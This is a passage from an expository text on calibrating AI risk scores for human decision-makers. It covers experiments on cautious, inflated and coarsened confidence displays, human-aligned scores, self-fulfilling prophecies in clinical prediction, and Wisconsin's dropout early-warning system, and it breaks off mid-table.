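*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on a cautious display of this kind. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw a model's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test with neither feedback nor the model.

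The model was right about 94 percent of the time, and participants knew this. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The model's original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate model, because it had learned from people's probability judgments. Their reliability penalty, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration, was 0.036.
- The recalibrated probabilities had a penalty of only 0.005. More than 80 percent of them were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.
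- The categorical display said only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious display improved people's own calibration. Among people who saw it, the average reliability penalty fell from 0.063 before they encountered the model to 0.041 in the final test. The penalty hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

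According to the researchers' fitted curves, when an average participant gave a cell a 5 percent chance of being a blast, the true chance was about 30 percent before they saw the cautious display and about 17 percent afterwards. A doctor who treats above a threshold of 20 percent would be wrong to withhold treatment in the first case and right to withhold it in the second. With a threshold of 50 percent, the change would make no difference, because both chances are below it.

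Participants learned to be less certain in general, but they apparently did not learn which cells deserved more or less certainty. After the researchers corrected statistically for overall overconfidence, judgments from the final test were only slightly more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than those from the beginning, and the gain looked similar in every group. That comparison was exploratory and relied on reading a graph.

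The recalibrated display probably failed because a calibrated model with 94 percent accuracy must give scores close to certainty in most cases, and the novices were already overconfident. The display encouraged them to be as confident as the model, though they were much less accurate.

The experiment tested learning, so it doesn't show that people decide better while using a cautious model. Its result is therefore compatible with the finding that inflated advice improves assisted answers. The researchers suggest that the best display for assisting a decision may be the opposite of the best one for teaching. They tested people only in the same session, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

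### The objection from deception

Vodrahalli and colleagues admit that their display can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. A hidden distortion is dishonest, and it works only while users behave as the designer expects.

Suppose a person changes her answer only if the AI's confidence in a different answer is more than 10 points above her own. On a puzzle with several possible answers, she is 40 percent sure of hers, and the AI's answer has a 45 percent chance of being right. She ought to switch but doesn't. If the AI adds 10 points to every score, it shows 55 percent and she switches. She will now follow the AI exactly when its answer is more likely to be right than hers.

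A colleague without this bias uses the same display. He is also 40 percent sure of his answer, and the AI's answer has a 35 percent chance of being right. The AI shows 45 percent, so he switches to its answer, which is less likely to be right than his own. The first person will make the same mistake if she loses her bias with experience. If she finds out about the inflation and subtracts 10 points, the inflated score will help her no more than the calibrated one did. The 2022 experiments could not reveal such changes, because participants never learned which answers were right and the researchers assumed that each person's behavior stayed the same.

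Inflation also harms users whose threshold isn't 50 percent. With α = 1 and β = 1, every patient whose risk is between 20 and 40 percent gets a displayed risk below 20 percent. A doctor with a threshold of 20 percent would leave all of them untreated, although she should treat every one. The problem did not arise in the experiments because both kinds of error counted equally. That made 50 percent the right threshold, and inflation never moves a score across it.

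The researchers in the blood-cell experiment also reject secret misreporting. They want the calibrated probability to remain available, and they want any teacher using an altered version to be open about its purpose. This openness might not weaken the teaching much, since their participants knew how accurate the model was and still learned from its cautious scores. An exaggeration meant to persuade would be much harder to disclose without losing its effect.

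### Merging scores instead of distorting them

A designer can also influence decisions by leaving detail out. Vodrahalli and colleagues ran a small test with 100 people in which two of the displays gave the AI's answer about a painting with the same confidence every time. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points when that confidence was equivalent to 75 percent and by 11.2 points when it was equivalent to 97.5 percent, compared with 10.2 for the original advice and 12.8 for the inflated advice. The groups had only 23 to 28 members and started from different levels, so we can't rank the displays from these figures. But there is no sign in them that people needed the detail. A constant 90 percent would have been just as simple and also calibrated, since the AI was right on 90 percent of the paintings.

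Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, turn this idea into a method. They merge the scores into a few categories and tell users where the boundaries are. Suppose a loan officer gives the AI too little weight. When she finds an application slightly doubtful, she approves it only if the AI's score for repayment is above 70, although the correct cutoff is 50, so she wrongly rejects applicants who score between 50 and 70. If she sees only "above 50", she can't tell a 55 from a 95. As long as scores above 50 average more than 70, she has reason to approve all of these applicants, and she has been told nothing false.

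Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the user's own impression of a case, some two-category display is better than the full score for any user who misjudges the evidence, under mild assumptions about how she reads the categories. Designers rarely know that impression, so they need a single cut point for all cases. Moving the cut point changes which cases get a "yes" and how strong a "yes" or "no" is as evidence, which in turn changes who follows it. If small moves hardly affect who follows the message, and those who follow it are typical of all users, the best cut point is close to the score at which someone with no other information would change her decision. For a calibrated score, this is the action threshold, which is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and 0.2 for the doctor.

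Merging scores can help one doctor and hurt another, as the sixty patients from the earlier example show. Their scores were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and both errors were equally bad. Merging 0.5 with 0.8 puts thirty patients in the upper category, of whom 18 are ill, so the display shows 0.6 for them and 0.4 for the others, and it is still perfectly calibrated. The doctor who averages her own confidence with the score, and treats if the result is above one half, now gets 36 decisions right instead of 30. But a doctor who knows the whole table gets 42 right instead of 48, because she can no longer separate the patients at 0.5 from those at 0.8. The best monotone policy gets 42 right with either display.

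### Testing the cut point

To test the method, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays and earned a bonus for every correct decision. The applications were real past ones, and the researchers knew whether each applicant had repaid on time.

| Specialists saw the application and | Correct decisions |
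|---|---|
| nothing else | 67.8% |
| the full AI score | 69.8% |
| whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The theory's recommended cut point of 50 did 4 points better than the full score (standard error 1.7). Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced the advantage to 2.9 points (standard error 1.4). Specialists also decided about 7 percent faster with this cut point than with the full score. The cut points of 30 and 70 were no real improvement over having no AI, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result.

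Approving every loan would have been right 66 percent of the time, and following the AI every time would have been right 82 percent of the time. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI had, so a lender free to automate would have done better without them. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the situation where coarsening is most harmful, such as when a doctor has strong evidence of her own and needs to know whether a score that contradicts it is 0.55 or 0.95. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from coarsening when members of the public checked facts.

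Coarsening a score is more honest than inflating it, but it still withholds information that some people want. When the specialists could choose, 69 of the 149 asked for the full score, 45 for two categories and 35 for no AI. A single cut point also suits only users with similar thresholds. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing among the three cut points for each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. They have registered an experiment with personalized displays, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025).

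There may be a limit to how much such a redesign can help. Braghieri (2026) shows in *Paternalistic Information Design* that coarser information can sometimes lead a biased person to the best decisions without losing any of the information's value. But he also proves that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in the decisions where an ideal reasoner would gain most from the information.

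## Can a score be fitted to the person who uses it?

Inflating a score or merging its values changes what every user sees, whatever she already believes about the case. For the sixty patients, the score also needs to depend on the doctor's own confidence, so that it can show different numbers for the two groups that now both score 0.5.

Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez worked out how to build such a score in their 2023 paper. They first defined the property that the score for the sixty patients lacks.

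### Human-alignment

A score is *human-aligned* with its user if a positive outcome never becomes less likely when her own confidence and the score both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. With h for her own confidence and b for the score, this means that

P(y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

(The term is unrelated to "AI alignment".) Real scores seldom meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far a score departs from it. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest drop in the rate of positive outcomes between two groups in this order. The *expected alignment error* is the average drop over all such pairs, counting pairs with no drop as zero.

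For the sixty patients, the rate of illness drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when the score is 0.5 and the doctor's confidence rises from middle to high. It drops by the same amount when her confidence is high and the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The maximum alignment error is therefore 0.6. There are twenty pairs of groups, counting each group paired with itself, in which neither the score nor the confidence falls from the first group to the second. The rate of illness drops in only the two pairs above, so the expected alignment error is 1.2/20 = 0.06.

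Both measures are crude guides to harm. The expected error gives two tiny groups as much weight as two large ones, and neither measure accounts for the user's action threshold. For the 200 patients with a possible lung illness, the maximum error is 0.3, yet the reversal results in only 4 fewer correct decisions.

A human-aligned score can also be useless. The echo, which only restates the doctor's own confidence, is perfectly aligned with her because illness becomes more common as her confidence and the echo rise together, but it adds nothing to her decisions. Alignment affects how easily she can use the information in a score, but an aligned score may contain nothing she doesn't already know.

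Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez proved that when a score is human-aligned, some monotone policy is as good as the best possible policy (Theorem 5). If the score is aligned only to within an error of α, some monotone policy has an average utility within

α × ([u(1,1) − u(0,1)] + 3/2 × [u(0,0) − u(1,0)])

of the best. (Corvelo Benz and colleagues repeat this bound with u(0,1) as the last term. That must be a slip, because adding the same amount to both utilities for ill patients would then change the bound without changing any decision.)

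To see why such a policy exists, let α be the maximum alignment error and c the action threshold. Suppose the doctor treats a patient if the rate of illness is at least c + α/2 in that patient's group, or in any group that is no higher on either number. This policy is monotone, because raising either number never removes a group from that comparison. Every group she treats has a rate of at least c − α/2, because a group's rate can't be more than α below the rate of a group that is no higher on either number. Every group she leaves untreated has a rate below c + α/2. She can therefore go wrong only in groups whose rate is within α/2 of c, where the two actions are almost equally good.

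By this argument, the doctor who counts a missed illness as 4 and a needless treatment as 1 loses at most 2.5α per patient, compared with 5.5α by the theorem's formula. The theorem's bound is larger partly because its definition of approximate alignment is looser and lets a small share of cases break the rule. Even the tighter bound is far above the actual loss in most examples. For the sixty patients, with both errors equally bad, it allows a loss of up to 36 right decisions, and the actual loss is 6.

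### Calibrating within each level of own confidence

A hospital can make a score human-aligned by calibrating it separately for patients about whom the doctor's own confidence was low, middle or high. This is a case of *multicalibration*, which means calibration within each of several chosen groups of cases as well as overall.

Theorem 8 of the 2023 paper proves that this is sufficient. If the score is calibrated at every level of h, then P(y = 1 | h, b) = b for every h and b, so the rate of illness rises with the score and, at a given score, doesn't depend on h. If each group's rate is only within ε of its score, the rate can fall by at most 2ε from one group to another with an equal or higher score, because the first rate is at most ε above its score and the second is at most ε below.

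The condition is stronger than alignment requires, because alignment depends only on the order of the rates. A score that showed 0.4 where the true rate was 0.2, and 0.6 where it was 0.8, would be miscalibrated but still perfectly aligned. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez suspect that a method aimed directly at alignment would need less data than multicalibration, but they don't offer one.

They give two methods for correcting a score. One adapts a general multicalibration algorithm that works even when the chosen groups overlap. Its guarantee requires an amount of data that grows roughly as 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerated error α multiplies the data by about 45. Levels of own confidence never overlap, however, and this permits a much simpler method whose data requirement grows only as 1/α², so halving the error multiplies the data by about four:

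1. Collect past cases with the doctor's own confidence, stated before she saw any score, together with the classifier's score and the outcome.
2. Separate the cases by level of own confidence.
3. Within each level, sort the cases by score and cut them into bins with equal numbers of cases.
4. Replace every score in a bin with the fraction of that bin's cases that were positive.
5. For a new case, ask for the doctor's confidence, find the bin for her level and the original score, and show her that bin's fraction.

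If we give each original score its own bin, the sixty patients get these corrected scores:

| Own confidence | Original score 0.4 | Original score 0.5 | Original score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | none | none |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.8 | none |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The doctor now sees only two different scores. Thirty patients have a score of 0.2, and 6 of them are ill. The other thirty have a score of 0.8, and 24 of them are ill. If both errors are equally bad, she treats when the score is above one half and gets 48 decisions right. That is the most anyone could get right with the two original numbers, and 6 more than the best monotone policy got right before the correction. The corrected scores also match the true frequencies of illness, unlike the inflated confidence that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested.

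The number of bins matters because bins that are too wide average out the reversal they are meant to correct. Suppose the hospital uses two bins per level. The thirty patients at high confidence then split into two bins of fifteen, each with ten patients from a group where eight are ill and five from the group where two are. On average, 9 of the 15 patients in each bin are ill. Both bins therefore show 0.6, so the doctor treats all thirty patients and her total falls back to 42.

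The corrected score already includes the doctor's confidence, so she should act on it alone. If she averages the two out of habit, she counts her own view twice. When both kinds of error count equally, this happens to do no harm here, and she still gets 48 right. But suppose a missed illness is a loss of 3 and a needless treatment a loss of 1, so that she should treat when the probability of illness is above 0.25. Acting on the corrected score alone gives a total loss of 24. Averaging it with her own confidence lifts every middle and high patient above the threshold, so she treats them all and her loss is 28, the same as without the classifier.

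A program could apply the threshold to the corrected score just as well as she can. Under the ideal policy, she has nothing to contribute after stating her confidence, unless she knows something that her stated confidence doesn't convey. She may report "high" confidence for two patients for quite different reasons, and the correction can't reflect that difference.

### Evidence from four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez looked for the effect of alignment in existing records of people judging paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. The records held 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, all of whom had been told that the advice was 80 percent accurate. They sorted people's own confidence into three levels and the AI's scores into eight bins. They then measured how well the AI's scores, people's confidence before the advice, and their confidence afterwards each distinguished positive from negative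 cases.

| Task | Maximum alignment error | AUROC of AI | AUROC of people before advice | AUROC of people after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Paintings | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Incomes | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

Advice helped people in every task, but they beat the AI only in the cities task, where alignment was best. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez take this as support for their theorems, though they advise caution about the conclusion.

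The support for an effect of alignment is very weak. If alignment were the main influence, people should have trailed the AI most on incomes, the worst-aligned of the four tasks, but they trailed it there by only 0.001. They trailed it by far more on paintings, where alignment was good, and beat it by 0.003 on cities.

The size of the AI's lead over unaided people fits the results better. That lead was 0.140 on paintings, 0.074 on sarcasm, 0.054 on cities and 0.027 on incomes. People who used the advice fell short of the AI on the two tasks with large leads and about equaled it on the two with small leads. The tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and much else, and four tasks are too few to separate these influences from alignment.

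The theorem predicts only that people with a misaligned score will fall short of the best possible use of both numbers, which the comparison with the AI doesn't measure. It doesn't predict that they will do worse than the AI, since the best monotone policy never does. Where people did worse than the AI, they were failing to find even that policy.

The alignment errors are also less reliable than one might expect from 15,063 predictions. Each task had only about 32 different questions, with over a hundred people answering each one. All the answers to a question share a single outcome, and each of the eight bins holds an average of four questions, so one unusual question could create or remove a reversal. For paintings and cities, the answer that counted as positive was chosen at random for each question, and different choices could have produced different errors. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues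 later sorted the same records into four levels and ten bins, the maximum error was 0.065 for cities, 0.108 for paintings, 0.130 for sarcasm and 0.673 for incomes. The order of the tasks stayed the same, but the error was five times as large as before for cities and more than twice as large for incomes.

These records give stronger evidence that, at every level of initial confidence, people raised their own estimates more when the AI's score was higher. People did the same in the card game, and a misaligned score is a problem because they respond this way.

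### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez designed the card game mentioned earlier so they could test alignment within one task. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 of a pile's 65 cards and guessed the color of a card from the whole pile, first before and then again after seeing the AI's score for red. A correct final guess earned a point worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

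The AI was calibrated by design. Each of its twelve scores, from 1/13 to 12/13, went with two equally common piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by changing how they picked the 21 visible cards. One group saw a random selection. In the other groups, the selection favored red or black cards, with odds of four to one.

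Suppose the two piles with a score of 8/13, or 62 percent, contain 33 and 47 red cards. (These two numbers are invented, but the skew is the one in the study.) On average, participants would see about this many red cards among their 21:

| Red cards in the pile | Random selection | Skewed toward the score | Skewed away from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 65 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 47 of 65 | 15 | 10 | 19 |

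With a random selection, people see more red cards from the pile that has more, so their confidence ranks the piles correctly. Skewing the selection away from the score exaggerates the difference, while skewing it toward the score overshoots and causes the mild reversals described earlier.

About 100 people played in each of these three groups. A fourth group of 100 saw cards with the reversing skew, but with scores that the researchers had corrected by the binning method, using four levels of own confidence and five bins per level. They estimated the corrections from the games of another 302 people, which brought the total to 703. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured these errors:

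| Group | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Skewed away from the score | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Skewed toward the score | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Skewed toward the score, corrected | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

The correction removed about two thirds of the expected alignment error and two fifths of the maximum alignment error. It barely changed the calibration error, which was already low. Among the three groups with the original AI, the worst-aligned one had the lowest calibration error, though the differences in calibration error are presumably due to chance, since the AI was calibrated by design.

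The researchers counted a guess as right if it named the pile's more common color, regardless of which card the computer had drawn. They looked separately at games where a participant's first guess was wrong and games where it was right, because the groups differed in how often the visible cards misled people.

When their first guess was wrong, people in each of the two better-aligned groups ended up right more often than people in the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. When their first guess was right, they stayed right less often, by 1 or 2 points. The evidence for the first difference was strong, with estimated odds of more than 100 to 1 that each of the two groups did better rather than worse than the worst-aligned group.

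This comparison has a flaw that separating the games doesn't remove. The skew changed people's alignment with the AI by changing which cards they saw, so it also changed when they were wrong. For example, when the score is 54 percent for red but the pile is mostly black, the AI points to the wrong color. A participant whose cards are skewed toward the score sees too many red cards and tends to make the same mistake, while one whose cards are skewed away from it sees mostly black cards and tends to guess correctly. People in the second group were seldom wrong at the same time as the AI, so when they were wrong, the AI could usually correct them. It could also mislead them more often when they were right, which fits the small losses among right first guesses. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that people's first guesses disagreed with the AI in more kinds of game in the better-aligned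 groups. Some of the 15 points therefore probably reflects how often the AI could correct a wrong guess, not how easily people could use its score.

Comparing the group with corrected scores to the worst-aligned group is a cleaner test, because both saw the same kinds of piles with the same skew. People with corrected scores were correct about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The odds that the correction helped were again above 100 to 1 when the first guess was right, but only 2.59 to 1, a probability of about 72 percent, when it was wrong.

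Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. A corrected score uses the participant's own confidence as an additional input, so it can be more informative than the original as well as better aligned. With the sixty patients, someone who follows the score without combining it with her own view gets 36 decisions right before the correction and 48 after it. Participants in the card game could have gained in the same way.

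Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if more data or narrower bins reduce the alignment error further. They may be right, but the room for improvement was small because the restriction to monotone policies worsened people's results only slightly in this game. A setting with larger reversals might show a larger benefit, but nobody has yet run such an experiment with professionals.

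### Learning from repeated decisions

Without corrected scores, a user might still discover the best policy through experience. As explained earlier, her regret over T decisions can be at least of the order of √(levels of own confidence × number of scores × T) if the score isn't aligned with her. For a perfectly aligned score, Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a learning method whose regret is at most of the order of

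√(levels of own confidence × T × log T).

When a new patient arrives, the method finds all earlier patients for whom the doctor had the same level of confidence. It calculates the total utility that each possible score threshold would have produced for those patients, then applies the threshold with the highest total to the new patient.

The number of scores doesn't matter because each past patient provides information about every threshold. If a patient had a score of 0.6 and turned out to be ill, every threshold below 0.6 would have led to the right decision and every threshold above it to the wrong one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result in statistics, guarantees that a sample of n cases gives a good estimate of an entire cumulative curve, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n however many points the curve has. The utility of each threshold depends on a few such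 curves, so the doctor can estimate the utility of every threshold from the same sample.

With four levels, 100 possible scores and 10,000 decisions, the expression without alignment comes to 2,000 and the one with alignment to about 607. Both leave out constant factors, so they don't predict actual losses. With only ten possible scores, they would be 632 and 607. Going by the bounds, alignment makes learning much easier when a score takes many values, but hardly any easier when a designer has already merged its values into a few categories.

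When a person's own confidence has only a few levels, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tighten the upper bound to √(T × log T), which doesn't grow with the number of levels. The last step of their proof still contains the fourth root of that number, but for four levels this factor is only 1.4.

Assuming alignment leads to a lasting loss when the assumption is false. With the sixty patients, the method would look for a single threshold for the high level, where the rates of illness are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. No threshold can leave out the middle group and treat the other two, so the method would settle at 42 right decisions, however many patients it was trained on. A slower learner that treated each combination separately would eventually reach 48. In general, the lasting loss is no greater than the bound in Theorem 5, so it is small if the maximum alignment error is small.

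The tests on real data mentioned earlier support this, since assuming alignment helped on every data set except incomes. Each of the eight data sets held between about 1,900 and 4,700 decisions, and the researchers averaged over 100 random orders. Two standard methods that also rely on rates rising with the score did about as well, so the benefit comes from the pattern in the data and not from the researchers' particular algorithm. The methods don't need perfect alignment, because the rate has to rise with the score at each level of the person's own confidence but doesn't have to rise with that confidence.

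An algorithm did all the learning in these tests. Unlike a doctor who remembers a few striking patients, it remembers thousands of cases and calculates the utility of every threshold, so the result shows the minimum experience a user would need. In the card game, participants did see the true color after each guess, but they played only 24 rounds, and there were 48 combinations of score and confidence level. Whether people learn faster from an aligned score is still unknown.

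### The price of a fitted score

To correct its score in this way, a hospital must have each doctor record her own confidence for every patient before she sees the score, both while the hospital collects data and afterwards. This takes time, and recording only a rough answer, such as a verdict without a confidence level, can lose the benefit.

The hospital also needs outcomes for patients at every level of confidence. With five bins at each of four levels, it has to estimate twenty frequencies. To estimate them all to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, it could need about 230 patients per bin, or 4,600 in all, and the maximum alignment error could still be 0.2. Halving the error would take about 18,000 patients. The researchers in the card game knew the true share of red cards in each pile and used it instead of the colors drawn, but a hospital learns only whether each patient was ill,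 and it doesn't always find that out.

These figures assume that all doctors can share one correction. But one doctor's "high" confidence may be another's "middle", so a correction that is right for the two on average may be wrong for each. Separate corrections for thirty doctors would require about 138,000 patients. A doctor's confidence can also drift toward the AI's after she has worked with it, as happened in the income experiment by Li and colleagues, and the old frequencies may then no longer fit her.

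A fitted score can also differ between people looking at the same patient. In the example, if a patient's original score is 0.5, a doctor with middle confidence sees 0.8 and a colleague with high confidence sees 0.2. Both scores are correct for the group of patients each doctor has in mind, but the two would have trouble discussing the case. A doctor who hesitates between "middle" and "high" has the same difficulty, because the score falls by 0.6 as she becomes more suspicious. If she notices this, she may start choosing her answer to get a particular score, and her recorded confidence will no longer mean what it meant in the data.

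Finally, the theorems cover only yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez think they could be extended to several actions and outcomes, but this would first require a new condition on the utilities to replace the simple one that gives the doctor her threshold. They expect much more difficulty with sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment in which each step affects the next.

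## Can a score stay calibrated in use and still do no good?

Guessing a card's color in the card game didn't change it, but a hospital that acts on a score can change the outcome the score predicts. A patient's chance of living another six months depends partly on whether doctors treat her, and they may decide that based on her predicted survival.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

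*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that has always given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those most likely to survive six months. Its model predicts survival from tumor growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

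Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for fast-growing tumors but does nothing for slow-growing ones:

| Tumor | Score for survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors when only slow-growing tumors are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.7 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Under the new policy, 20 patients lose their six months. Yet the score's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitors only discrimination would conclude that the model is working better than before.

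Monitoring calibration would show that the score of 0.4 is now too high. The usual remedy is to update the model, but here that would hide the harm. The updated score for fast-growing tumors is 0.2, which stays perfectly calibrated for as long as the hospital withholds treatment from these patients, because new data will keep showing that they rarely survive.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose hospitals withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent, and this excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO improves enough to help these patients, doctors may not find out, because none of them receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That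 could help, but the hospital would have to record which decisions the score affected.

A helpful policy can make a score look worse. Suppose that among 200 untreated patients, 100 have a 10 percent risk of a heart attack and 100 have a 40 percent risk. Doctors start giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, and the high-risk patients' score of 0.4 is now twice their observed rate of heart attacks. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, it would end a program that was preventing heart attacks.

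### What follows if the score stays calibrated

The formal result of van Amsterdam and colleagues concerns a score that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it. They assume two groups of patients, one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only the group whose score is above some threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, *a score that was calibrated before deployment remains calibrated only if treatment makes no difference to the outcome in the group whose treatment changed.*

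The proof is short. A threshold separates the two groups, so they must have different scores. Each score therefore belongs to one group, and calibration means that it equals that group's survival rate. If the score is right both before and after, the rate hasn't changed. But for each group,

rate after − rate before = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment),

so wherever treatment changed, its effect must be zero.

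Part of this holds for any number of groups. If a score is calibrated, the expected number of survivors is the sum of the patients' scores. If the patients are alike in both periods, that sum is the same, so the expected number of survivors is the same too. When several kinds of patient share a score, some may do better and others worse, as long as the changes cancel out.

A score that stays calibrated in use can still help with treatment decisions, because treatment has downsides that the predicted outcome leaves out. Suppose the cancer hospital uses the same score the other way round and gives radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumors. Survival stays at 70 and 40, the score remains exactly calibrated, and 100 patients avoid side effects from a treatment that would not have helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a score which stays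 calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. The theorem shows only that such a score has not improved the outcome it predicts. Continued calibration is still a bad sign if the score is meant to prevent that outcome.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools use dropout predictions to help keep students from dropping out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) write in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", since it should bring a student help that makes dropping out less likely.

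Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It estimated each middle-school student's probability of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts about the student and the student's school, such as attendance, test scores and family income. It also labeled each student low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores regularly.

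Perdomo and colleagues compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students with the students' outcomes. The scores had an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students.

The scores were not calibrated, because they consistently understated students' chance of graduating. The gaps were far too large to be explained by the warning system helping students graduate. White students with a score of about 0.35, for example, graduated 80 percent of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because schools mainly need to rank their students, and those with higher scores did graduate more often. But in their own figures, non-White students with a score of about 0.6 also graduated 80 percent of the time, so a school that ranked everyone together would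 have put the White students first for help although both groups were equally at risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Students scoring just below a cutoff of about 0.755 were labeled high risk, and those just above it moderate risk. The two groups were nearly alike, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff could be attributed to the label. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

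These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a large one. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the range around the cutoff from which they included students. They say that their conclusions don't depend much on this range, which is true of the uncertainty but not of the estimate. The design also compares only the effects of one label and another on students near the cutoff, so it can't show what the whole system achieved or whether it helped students at much higher risk.

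### Students or schools?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, and tested both on about 40,000 other students. Among the 11 percent of students each model placed at highest risk, 61 percent graduated for the full model and 68 percent for the school-based model.

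The researchers argue that helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. This follows if the help adds the same amount, say 5 percentage points, to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Each group has about 4,400 students, so either would gain about 220 graduates. But if the help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the group chosen by individual scores and 176 in the school-based group. The comparison therefore depends on an untested assumption about the help. The researchers point out that the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, so its members might respond more readily.

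Targeting schools also needs less data, and it allows measures such as smaller classes that can't be given to one student at a time. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produced 10 percent of its dropouts. The main disadvantage of targeting schools is that it overlooks struggling students in successful ones.

### Why a good forecast may change nothing

One possible reason is that the staff could already predict the outcomes themselves, so even an accurate score added little. Perdomo and colleagues found that small rural districts used the system less, and suggest this is because teachers there know their students personally. But they had no record of what teachers or counselors would have predicted without the scores, so they couldn't test this explanation.

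Staff may also have no effective action to take. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding help that works, not finding the students who need it. They cite a randomized trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where after a year early warning systems had slightly reduced chronic absence but had not affected suspensions or low grades. In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused its system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs.

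*Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a 2013 trial with 19,116 patients. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not improve outcomes. We can't tell from this result whether the nurses already knew, could do nothing more, or couldn't get a doctor to act.

Even when staff learn something new and have an effective treatment, the score may direct it to the wrong people. An ordinary risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is under the care that people have been receiving. To decide whom to treat, a doctor needs the *benefit* of treatment, which is the difference between two risks:

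benefit = P(bad outcome if untreated) − P(bad outcome if treated).

The action threshold in the earlier examples was for an illness that was already present or absent when the doctor decided. When her action can change the outcome, she should treat if the benefit, multiplied by the harm of the bad outcome, exceeds the cost of treating. Here are three invented groups of 100 patients:

| Group | Deaths if untreated | Deaths if treated | Deaths prevented |
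|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle risk | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| High risk | 90 | 88 | 2 |

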